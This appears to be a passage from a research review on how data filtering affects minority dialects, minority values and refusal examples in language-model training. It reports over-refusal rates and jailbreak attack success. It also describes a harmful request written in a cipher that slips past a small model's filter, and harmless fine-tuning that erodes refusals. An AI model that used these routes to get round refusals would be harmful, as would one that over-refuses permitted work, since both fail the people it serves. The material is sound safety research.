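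In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing bad data at scale, and less by picking out a tiny "golden" subset. Spam is useless to a model of any size, so a cut-off that removes only spam should transfer well from small models to large ones. They also found no clear trend beyond noise between computing budget and the best share of the data to keep. They think the trend that Mizrahi and colleagues report probably comes from extrapolation.

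The two results may be compatible. The largest model that Nait Saada and colleagues describe has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^20 operations. In the BETR experiments, keeping 10% of the data began to work better than keeping 3% at around 10^21 operations, within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues measured. Extrapolation can explain the predicted move to 30%, but probably not the move from 3% to 10%. The two groups also scored documents differently, so neither result is conclusive.

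Another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues suggests that strict filters can make models worse at predicting some of the text that developers chose as good. They divided a reference set of educational and technical documents into ten groups by classifier score, then tested models trained on increasingly filtered web text. As the filter tightened, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one, which most resembled ordinary web pages. They consider this useful because the bottom group is more likely to contain noise and benchmark scores rose. But a plainly worded refusal or a dialect post might also fall in that group, and adding such examples to the reference set would then do little to protect them under a strict cut-off.

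In a second simple model by Mohri and colleagues, the probability of a correct answer is the share of similar training texts that are correct, so a filter helps on a topic only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct texts than of the wrong ones. Suppose 80% of pages about a dangerous drug interaction are correct. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 89%. If the correct pages are mostly plain forum posts and the filter keeps only 2% of them, but still keeps 5% of the wrong pages, the correct share falls to 62%.

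### No safety results at different cut-offs

None of these six studies reports how refusals, over-refusals or harmful answers change as a filter gets stricter. The closest result is for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gao and colleagues' method raised the score by about 3 points for a Qwen model compared with ordinary DPO, but lowered it by 1 to 2 points for Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. With 60% of the pairs, Mistral scored 4 points higher than with ordinary DPO. These results don't show a consistent direction, and the test contains hardly any requests that a model should decline.

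Mizrahi and colleagues tested their models on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, but reported the results only as part of an average for common-sense reasoning and at a single cut-off. Nait Saada and colleagues used RewardBench, which contains some questions about refusals, but didn't report the results for those questions separately. Neither Mizrahi and colleagues nor Mohri and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning, which is when developers usually teach refusals.

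For preference data and general ability, there is fairly good evidence that a cut-off tuned on a small model can be too strict for a large one, but the size of the effect on web text is disputed. It is still a guess that the lost examples include a disproportionate share of refusals and edge cases. Checking this would mean labelling the pairs that fall between the two cut-offs, such as the 1,700 in the worked example, and counting how many are refusals or edge cases.

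## Minority dialects, groups and values in filtered data

Premise 4 is that selection removes refusals, edge cases and minority values, among other things. The part about minorities depends less on invented examples, because several teams have run real filters and counted what the filters kept.

A filter can remove a group's way of writing, mentions of the group, or the group's values, and it can remove any one of these without the others. Many African Americans use African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar. A forum post in AAL about a faulty gearbox contains the dialect but doesn't mention the group. An encyclopedia article about Black churches mentions the group in standard English. A column arguing that grown children should obey their parents may express a minority value without using the dialect or mentioning the group. A filter trained on Wikipedia might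 easily keep the article and drop the other two.

### Which writers a quality filter prefers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Its positive examples come from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and its negative examples are ordinary web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score with facts about the school and its surroundings.

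Schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values added about 1 point, and so did raising the share of adults with a degree by 17 percentage points. These effects are modest, and the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

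Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. A student's short first-person account of being followed around a shop would score poorly even in perfect standard English. The filter also gave similar scores to news from factually reliable and unreliable outlets, so a high score is poor evidence that a text is accurate.

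Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader audit in *AboutMe*. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran each site and where, then scored another page from each site with six quality filters and four language classifiers that detect English. For most filters, they looked at whose pages scored in the bottom and top tenths.

Topic had the largest effect here too. With a copy of the GPT-3 filter, a third of home inspectors' pages fell in the lowest tenth of scores, while 38% of news correspondents' pages reached the top tenth. Location also had an effect. CLD2, one of the language classifiers, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. After the team accounted for topic and page length, all four language classifiers still gave Asian sites the lowest scores. Some of these sites' pages mixed English with another language,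 and the classifiers also misclassified English text full of local names as non-English.

Other results went against what the team expected. Every filter favoured individuals over organisations overall, although the team had thought organisations would do better because they can afford editors. One set of simple rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The study did not measure race or gender. Before the comparison, the team also excluded pages that a fastText classifier rated as unlikely to be English, which may have removed some writing far from standard English.

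### How much African American Language remains

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 pretraining datasets for African American Language (AAL), using a dialect classifier developed on tweets. The classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as AAL in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that another classifier rates as educational.

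The datasets differ in more than their filters, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without its block list, which removes any page containing a listed word. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, the block list removed about 37% of the documents labelled AAL but only about 8% of all documents. It also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that leave out "is", as in "he running", were the most common feature before the block list was applied but were much less common afterwards. A block list involves no model, so this loss did not depend on model size.

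The dialect labels are unreliable, however. Three AAL speakers trained in linguistics checked a sample of C4 documents. They found features of AAL in 45% of the documents that the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The datasets may therefore contain even less AAL than the counts suggest, and some of what the block list removed was probably spam.

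### Small and large filters on the same dialect

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. The dialect classifier had rated half of these documents at least 80% likely to be AAL and the other half at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety common in newspapers and on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average.

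These filters allow a rare comparison of small and large scorers on minority text. Ten are small classifiers or models that count word sequences. The other six rely on large language models, which either rate documents directly or supply the ratings for training a smaller classifier. The team names two of the three filters that did not score AAL lower, and both are small filters that use Wikipedia as a standard of good text. So at least five of the six filters based on large models scored AAL lower, compared with seven or eight of the ten small ones. If small size were the main cause, the filters based on large models should have done so less often than the small ones.

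The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The filters differ in what they reward as well as in size. One asks whether a page is educational, for example, and another whether it resembles Wikipedia.
- Counting filters shows only the direction of the preference. A small filter could still penalise AAL more heavily than a large one.
- If the labels are as unreliable here as in C4, less than a third of the "AAL" documents contained the dialect. The filters may have been marking down lists of search terms.
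- The AAL documents were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the model-based filters they tested favour longer pages.

Topic may also explain why two Wikipedia-based filters were exceptions. In Lucy and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about music and film, and many of the documents labelled AAL contain song lyrics or musicians' names.

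Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on hip hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of AAL speakers' conversations. Most filters scored the transcripts highest. But the test included no matching transcripts in White Mainstream English, so it doesn't measure how much the dialect itself lowers a score. To do that, researchers would need to score the same messages written in both varieties.

### Mentions of people and groups

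Results are more mixed in audits that count mentions of people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. They looked for named people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

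| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
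| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Both word lists and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men within each origin group. The third classifier, Google's widely used Perspective, showed almost no gap. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more text overall. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the table, their share would fall to 21.2% with C4's block list and rise to 24.7% with the OpenWebText filter. A pipeline that used both would probably increase women's share of mentions.

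Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm to women from filters meant to remove toxic text. But among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and many developers would exclude such pages on purpose. The word lists also make clear mistakes. For example, "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list. The quality filters do not make up for this by removing abuse. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all the sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Removing harmful text also has drawbacks, including possible effects on how well the trained model recognises toxicity.

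People with a Wikidata entry are mostly well known, so this audit provides little evidence about ordinary members of a group. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) searched image captions, rather than web pages, for words that name groups. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image, to keep the best-matching 30% of 12.8 million pairs. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content.

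They also ran face-analysis software on a sample of the images and found about 11,000 that contained exactly one face. Among these, there were 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Although the largest racial group was white, faces that the team's method grouped as Black passed the filter most often and those it grouped as Asian least often. These groups are rough because the method estimates race from images.

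For mentions, premise 4 holds for only some groups and filters. A developer can't assume that a filter harms every minority, or that a filter harmless to one group is harmless to the rest.

### Ten annotators who split seven to three

Values are easiest to study in preference data, where people choose between two answers. Suppose a user asks how to tell a child that her grandmother has died. Answer A is secular and answer B offers religious comfort. Seven of ten annotators prefer A and three prefer B.

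A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, usually turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the model to predict 70%, A's score must be higher than B's by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. For a split of nine to one, the gap would be about 2.2. Common ways of cleaning preference data would treat the example like this:

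| Rule | What happens to the 7–3 split |
|---|---|
| Keep pairs on which at least 8 of 10 annotators agree | The whole pair goes |
| Keep pairs with a reward gap of at least 1 | The whole pair goes, because the gap is 0.85 |
| Record only the majority's choice | The pair stays, labelled "A is better" |
| Treat each vote as an example and drop those with a loss above 0.69 | Seven votes stay and three go |

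The last rule filters by loss, which is −log(0.7), or 0.36, for each vote for A and −log(0.3), or 1.20, for each vote for B. It removes the votes for B and leaves seven annotators in complete agreement, so a model trained on the remaining data would learn that nobody wants the religious answer. Selective DPO ranks pairs by a similar loss and trains only on the easiest ones.

All four rules have a sensible purpose, because an annotator who clicks the wrong button also lowers agreement and raises the loss. With ten votes per pair, a developer can estimate how likely such slips are to explain a split. If annotators slip independently 5% of the time, three or more of the ten will slip on only about 1% of pairs, so a 7–3 split probably reflects real disagreement. If the comparison is confusing and they slip 20% of the time, three or more will slip on about a third of pairs. With only one vote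 per pair, a developer can't distinguish a slip from real disagreement by looking at that pair alone.

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report an average majority share of 63% in MultiPref, a preference dataset with about four human annotators per pair, and 74% in HelpSteer2, another such dataset. Requiring 80% agreement would remove a lot of both datasets.

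### Losing a minority without any filter

Standard reward modelling can lose the three votes for B even if no filter removes them. Halpern and colleagues note that most alignment datasets reduce several votes to a single majority label. They also show that a single reward model can't represent a split vote, because it has to rank either A or B higher. They measure the error as the squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer A and the share of reward models, by weight, that rank A higher. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single model that ranks A higher has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Two models have an error of zero if the one that ranks A higher has a weight of 0.7 and the one that ranks B higher has a weight of 0.3.

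The team trained sets of up to eight reward models, each based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets. In many cases, two to four models together matched the annotators' votes better than is possible for a single reward model of any size, so a larger one would not recover the minority's ranking.

Values can also be lost from preference data before anyone chooses between answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among AI-generated answers to everyday prompts. The team had selected some of these answers to represent opposing values, such as secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security.

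People's choices varied widely in every country, but answers in English from 21 language models nearly always favoured secular and self-expression values. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, so many of the missing values are not rare among people. Annotators are usually given a choice of answers drawn from the same model. When four answers were drawn this way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

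In the bereavement example, annotators would then usually see two secular answers. The three who wanted religious comfort would pick the one they disliked less, and the vote might even be unanimous. Changing the filter later could not add a religious answer that was never among the options.

The team tried to train Llama models to favour each of these values, using four common methods and an AI judge to pick the better answers. The methods mostly failed with standard candidate answers, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. They worked when the team asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from about half.

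Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so developers can check whether a disagreement among raters looks like error. PRISM, an earlier dataset known for its diverse annotators, has only one annotator per prompt, so it does not allow this check.

### Keeping the pairs on which a minority disagrees

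In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues reverse the usual filter. They compare the predictions of a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, with the choices of PRISM annotators from one country at a time. They drop the pairs where the global model already predicts the annotator's choice, because those pairs teach the model little about that country, and keep the pairs where the two disagree.

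They then reduce the weight of the sharpest disagreements, which they consider more likely to be errors or extreme views:

weight = min(1, exp((global score of chosen answer − global score of rejected answer) / β))

β controls how quickly the weight falls. In the worked example, with β set to 1, a vote for the religious answer would get a weight of exp(−0.85), or about 0.43. A lone vote against nine others would get about 0.11. Both stay in the training data, but the lone vote counts for much less.

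The team tested the method on seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. The table gives average accuracy for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, first on all test pairs and then only on those where the country's annotators disagree with the global model.

| Training data | All test pairs | Pairs where the country disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
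| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements only, reduced weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Tuned version, with a looser filter | 63.4% | 28.7% |

When trained only on disagreements, the model stopped predicting the preferences that the country shares with everyone else. Adding the weights fixed this. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy but was barely better than ordinary training on distinctive preferences. The version before tuning seems more useful for protecting a minority, since it roughly matched ordinary training in overall accuracy and got 41% of the distinctive pairs right, compared with 27% for ordinary training. Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on those pairs may also mean that a model has become skewed towards extreme views.

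Filtering did not improve Tülu 3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 62.9% when trained on all of a country's pairs and 61.4% with filtering and weighting. The team suggests that the larger model may overfit when trained on fewer pairs.

An ordinary filter might drop every pair on which a reward model disagrees with the annotator. By the same figures, such a filter would remove 41% of these countries' test pairs using the small model and nearly as many, 37%, using the 8-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in training as well as size, however, and nobody knows how many of the removed choices were mistakes.

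A country is also a crude stand-in for a minority. The seven countries include Australia and Canada, and each has minorities whose views a national average may hide. The PRISM conversations are almost entirely in English, and their candidate answers lack variety in the way Zhang and colleagues describe.

### When removal is the right choice

Developers have good reasons to discard some rare data. In the bereavement example, the three annotators might have preferred B because it insulted the grandmother's religion. The split would still be seven to three, but few developers would want to train on that preference. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is sometimes safer than reflecting the range of opinion on a sensitive topic.

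They also prove that a set of reward models can leave out extreme outliers and still match the annotators' votes fairly closely. Their definition of an outlier helps here because it depends on how often a reward model disagrees with people across all comparisons. A reward model that disagrees with nearly everyone about nearly everything would count as an outlier, but one that favours religious comfort and otherwise agrees with most people would not.

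Some dialect text is also poor training data. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that an AAL speaker was unlikely to have written about half of the C4 documents in which they found features of AAL. Some of these documents were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The annotators judged 29% of the documents inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, although their agreement about which texts were stereotyped was no better than chance. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in White Mainstream English. A model may need dialect text to understand its users even if it should not write in dialect.

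The people who wrote the text also have an interest in whether it is collected. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk, and Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather keep their pages out of training data.

These are reasons to remove particular texts after considering their content, not to set a cut-off on agreement or reward gap. Such a cut-off would remove both the insult and the religious comfort, because each has a gap of 0.85.

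## Refusals and edge cases in fine-tuning data

Premise 4 also covers refusals and edge cases, which models mostly learn to handle during fine-tuning. Developers often deliberately add refusals at this stage, as the Olmo 3 team did. But several routine cleaning steps can remove them, and most of these steps don't depend on a small model.

### How refusals leave a dataset

The simplest way to remove refusals is with keyword rules. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2023) used ChatGPT to write questions and answers on school and university subjects, then deleted refusals by searching for phrases such as "As an AI". These rules removed 1% to 2% of the examples. They made sense for that dataset, because a refusal to explain photosynthesis is a failed answer. In a dataset that includes harmful requests, the same rules would delete many of the answers that teach a model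 to decline them.

Deleting only the phrase can also affect safety. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on questions about Singapore. GPT-4 had written the answers, and thousands included a reminder that they came from an AI. The team put the answers into a simpler format and trained each model with and without the reminders. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful test questions with the reminders and 39.3% without them. The rate rose from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral but only from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2. The removed sentences were mostly disclaimers about out-of-date information, so a keyword rule may do more damage than the number of deleted refusals suggests.

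Quality scores that reward long, helpful answers are another likely cause of lost refusals, although the evidence is indirect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose reward model to compare two answers to the same harmful request. It usually gave the higher score to the answer from the model that had trained on refusals, so such scorers can rate a refusal highly. But when developers rank a whole dataset, a two-sentence refusal may score lower than detailed travel plans and essays written for other prompts, even if it is the best possible answer to its own prompt. Filtering by IFD score may also remove a stock refusal, but as a mismatched pair.

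Filters meant to remove harmful content can also remove refusals, because the refused request is harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rate the safety of each example in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. The model saw both the prompt and the response. When the team removed the worst-rated 20% of the dataset, they removed 33% of WildJailbreak and 44% of WildGuardMix, two subsets that developers include to make models safer.

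Deduplication is risky when it compares only responses. In the earlier example, it removed 199 of 200 identically worded refusals. Comparing each prompt and response together would keep most of them.

### Eight correct refusals

Reinforcement learning can drop refusals because the model already gets them right. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checker gives each answer a reward. The training signal for an answer is its advantage:

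advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a prompt asks for help tracking a former partner's phone. The model writes eight answers, all of them correct refusals with a reward of 1. The average is also 1, so each answer's advantage over the group is zero. The model would learn nothing from this prompt, so many developers drop it and sample another one. Zhang and Stratos (2026) explain in *ReNCE* that this practice, called zero-variance filtering, keeps the number of useful prompts in each training step stable.

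The filter usually does little harm, because the dropped prompt would not have changed the model. What gets dropped also depends on the model being trained, so if that model later starts to help with the tracking request, its rewards will differ again and the prompt will return to training.

Permanent removal is riskier. Zhang and Stratos permanently remove a prompt when more than 80% of the answers to it are correct. They skip prompts with more than half correct for the time being, and train on those where up to half of the answers are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct refusal and 0 for anything else, their rule would treat the tracking prompt like this:

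| Correct refusals out of 8 | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each harmful answer | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | Removes the prompt for good |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | Removes the prompt for good |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | Skips it for now |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Trains on it |

Zhang and Stratos tested their method on mathematics, where seven correct answers out of eight is a good result. For the tracking request, one harmful answer in eight is a serious failure, and that answer would have received the strongest correction in the table. If a model complies with the request 5% of the time and its answers are independent, it has a 94% chance of producing at least seven correct refusals out of eight, so the filter would almost certainly remove the prompt the first time it came up.

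Prompts that trigger over-refusals can drop out of training in the same way. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question about medication in all eight answers, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model can't learn from this prompt until it produces at least one acceptable answer.

This filtering involves a proxy only when a smaller model judges the difficulty of prompts beforehand, as when the Olmo 3 team reused prompts filtered with its 7-billion-parameter model to train the 32-billion-parameter one. Suppose a harmful request is written in a simple cipher. A small model may fail to decode it and produce eight confused but harmless replies, which the checker accepts. If the developer then drops the prompt as too easy, the larger model is never trained on it, even though it can read the cipher and might comply. A small model could also comply with requests that the large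 one already declines, but keeping those prompts in the pool would only waste some computing time.

### How many refusals a model needs

The loss of refusals matters more if a model needs many of them. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues tested how many are needed by adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and training two LLaMA models and one Falcon model on each mixture. The safety examples were harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5.

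Without the safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Adding 100 examples made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

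The main drawback of adding safety examples was over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds. A filter that removes some refusals from a dataset with too many could therefore improve the model.

In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with LLaMA 2 and tested different ways of choosing the safety examples. The table compares randomly chosen examples with refusals of harmful requests spread evenly over categories of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate is the share of disguised harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

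| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Harm score, random | Harm score, spread refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, spread refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and the attack success rate about 58%.

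These numbers give a rough idea of how much harm a filter could do. If it halves a set of 1,000 random safety examples, attack success rises from 7.1% to 8.7%. If it halves a set of 100, attack success rises from 38.7% to 50.7%. A retention rate that is almost harmless for a dataset with many refusals can therefore be harmful for one with few.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the data stays the same, but a filter would normally change that too. A random 5% of the largest mixture would contain about 50 safety examples and 1,000 general ones, so the number of safety examples would fall sharply but their share would not change. Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 general examples, so their results don't show whether the number or the share matters more. They warn that the effect may differ for larger or smaller datasets.

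### Which refusals help most

Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the safety examples into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most, and answers to ordinary instructions stayed about as helpful whichever type they added.

Spreading these refusals over categories such as violence, fraud and privacy helped further when examples were scarce. Interpolation from the table suggests that 100 refusals spread this way reduced attack success about as much as 130 randomly chosen safety examples. With 1,000 examples, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

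Another of the paper's methods chose refusals by their similarity to labelled examples of each type of harm. Adding 100 of these refusals cut the harm score to 1.39, 41% below that of the model without safety data. They add 0.5% to the training set, though the paper's abstract gives 0.05%. With 150 refusals the score was slightly worse, at 1.44, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

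The longer version of the study, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), reports the same comparison for four more models. With 50 added examples, spreading the refusals lowered the harm score of all four; Qwen2.5's fell from 1.47 to 1.31. As in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples.

The form of the request also matters. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on refusals of harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on refusals of harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A filter that keeps mostly refusals of questions could therefore make a model less safe than a filter that keeps the same number of refusals on the same topics, but mostly of instructions.

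A good selection rule would therefore keep refusals across many topics and forms of request, rather than the highest-scoring refusals overall. The evidence for this is moderate, because the experiments compared ways of adding safety examples, and none removed one kind of refusal entirely to test whether the other kinds compensated for its absence.

### Edge cases resemble labelling errors

There is less evidence on edge cases, and the best of it concerns safety classifiers, which label a request as harmful or safe without answering it. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult prompts in WildGuardMix by training a group of classifiers on part of the dataset and picking prompts from the rest that the group gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. People then described what the user was trying to achieve in each prompt and relabelled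 it.

The resulting 1,275 prompts were enough to train competitive classifiers. The best, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had the highest average score across five safety benchmarks of all the systems tested. A filter that kept only examples with a confident prediction would discard these prompts, so such a filter can remove a small but valuable group of examples.

But the new labels agreed with the original ones on only 72% of the prompts. About 360 of the 1,275 original labels were doubtful, so a developer would have had good reason to drop those prompts to reduce noise. The annotators also disagreed with each other on some prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifiers learned from corrected labels and written explanations, so the result supports relabeling borderline prompts rather than keeping them as they are.

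The study also suggests why a small model might score such prompts badly. Ferrao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe what the user wanted and compared its descriptions with human ones. The model's descriptions scored 0.50 for similarity in meaning to the human ones, while different people's descriptions scored 0.62 against each other. A scorer that misreads the purpose of a request can't reliably tell whether declining it is right. But the comparison includes only one model, so it doesn't show that a larger one would do better.

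### When selection makes a model safer

Losing refusal examples is only one way fine-tuning can make a model less safe. A model that declines harmful requests may also stop doing so after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Data selection can reduce this damage, without adding refusals, by removing the examples that cause most of it.

Li and colleagues found some support for this in a set of medical questions and answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the whole set raised its rate of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 15.3% on plain harmful questions, and from 36.7% to 95.8% on questions that included an attack designed to get around refusals. The team then scored every example with five reward models and, for each reward model, trained Llama-3 once on the 4,000 highest-scoring examples and once on the 4,000 lowest-scoring.

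The models trained on the highest-scoring data were safer with all five reward models, which is direct evidence against the idea that selecting for quality generally harms safety. How much safer they were depended on the reward model, and the five often gave their highest and lowest scores to different examples. The medical data contained no harmful requests, so the experiment did not test whether selecting high-scoring examples would preserve refusals.

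The same reward models were less useful for choosing between two versions of an answer. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the medical answers as structured lists without changing their meaning. Training on the rewritten answers reduced Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions from 15.3% to 4.5%. But four of the five reward models scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals more often than not, so a developer who used one of those four to choose between versions would usually have kept the less safe one.

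Selection by gradient size gives a similar result. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They compared three selections of 3,000 examples each from Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 harmless instructions: the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, and a random sample. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

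| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Large gradients mostly came from tasks such as classification, whose very short answers looked nothing like the model's usual long replies. Bach and colleagues suggest that training on these examples pulls the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Limiting the size of each training step helped only a little, so the choice of examples seems to matter more.

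They then trained models on four tasks in a row, filtering each batch of data. Averaged over the four stages, attack success on Qwen2.5 was 36.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% with training on medium-gradient examples. Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, because training on a random fifth of the data reduced attack success slightly, to 31.1%. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients reduced it further, to 8.4%, but lowered task performance by about a point.

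GraNd, which keeps the examples with the largest gradients, may protect rare examples, but in already safe models it would also favour the examples that did the most damage in these experiments. Filtering out examples with large gradients, however, might remove those that could correct over-refusal. If a model wrongly declines a harmless medical question, the correct answer differs a lot from what the model would write, so its gradient is probably large. This is a guess, because the main safety tests measured harmful answers, not over-refusal.

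The target model produced the scores in this experiment, so they don't show how a small proxy would have done. Both studies also started from models that had already learned to refuse. Adding refusals made such a large difference in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments because their starting models had not learned to refuse.

### A small scorer that removed safety data

*Follow the Gradient* comes closer to counting refusals before and after a small model selects the data. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to compare the gradients of the examples in Tulu 3 with those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of examples that aligned most closely with the unsafe responses, then trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the rest.

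The filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, about twice the rate for the whole dataset, so each subset's share of the training data fell by about a quarter. This partly supports premise 4, because a small scorer removed safety data disproportionately. However, the 8-billion-parameter judge removed similar shares, so a larger scorer did not clearly protect these subsets. The two scorers also used different methods, which makes the comparison a weak test of the effect of size.

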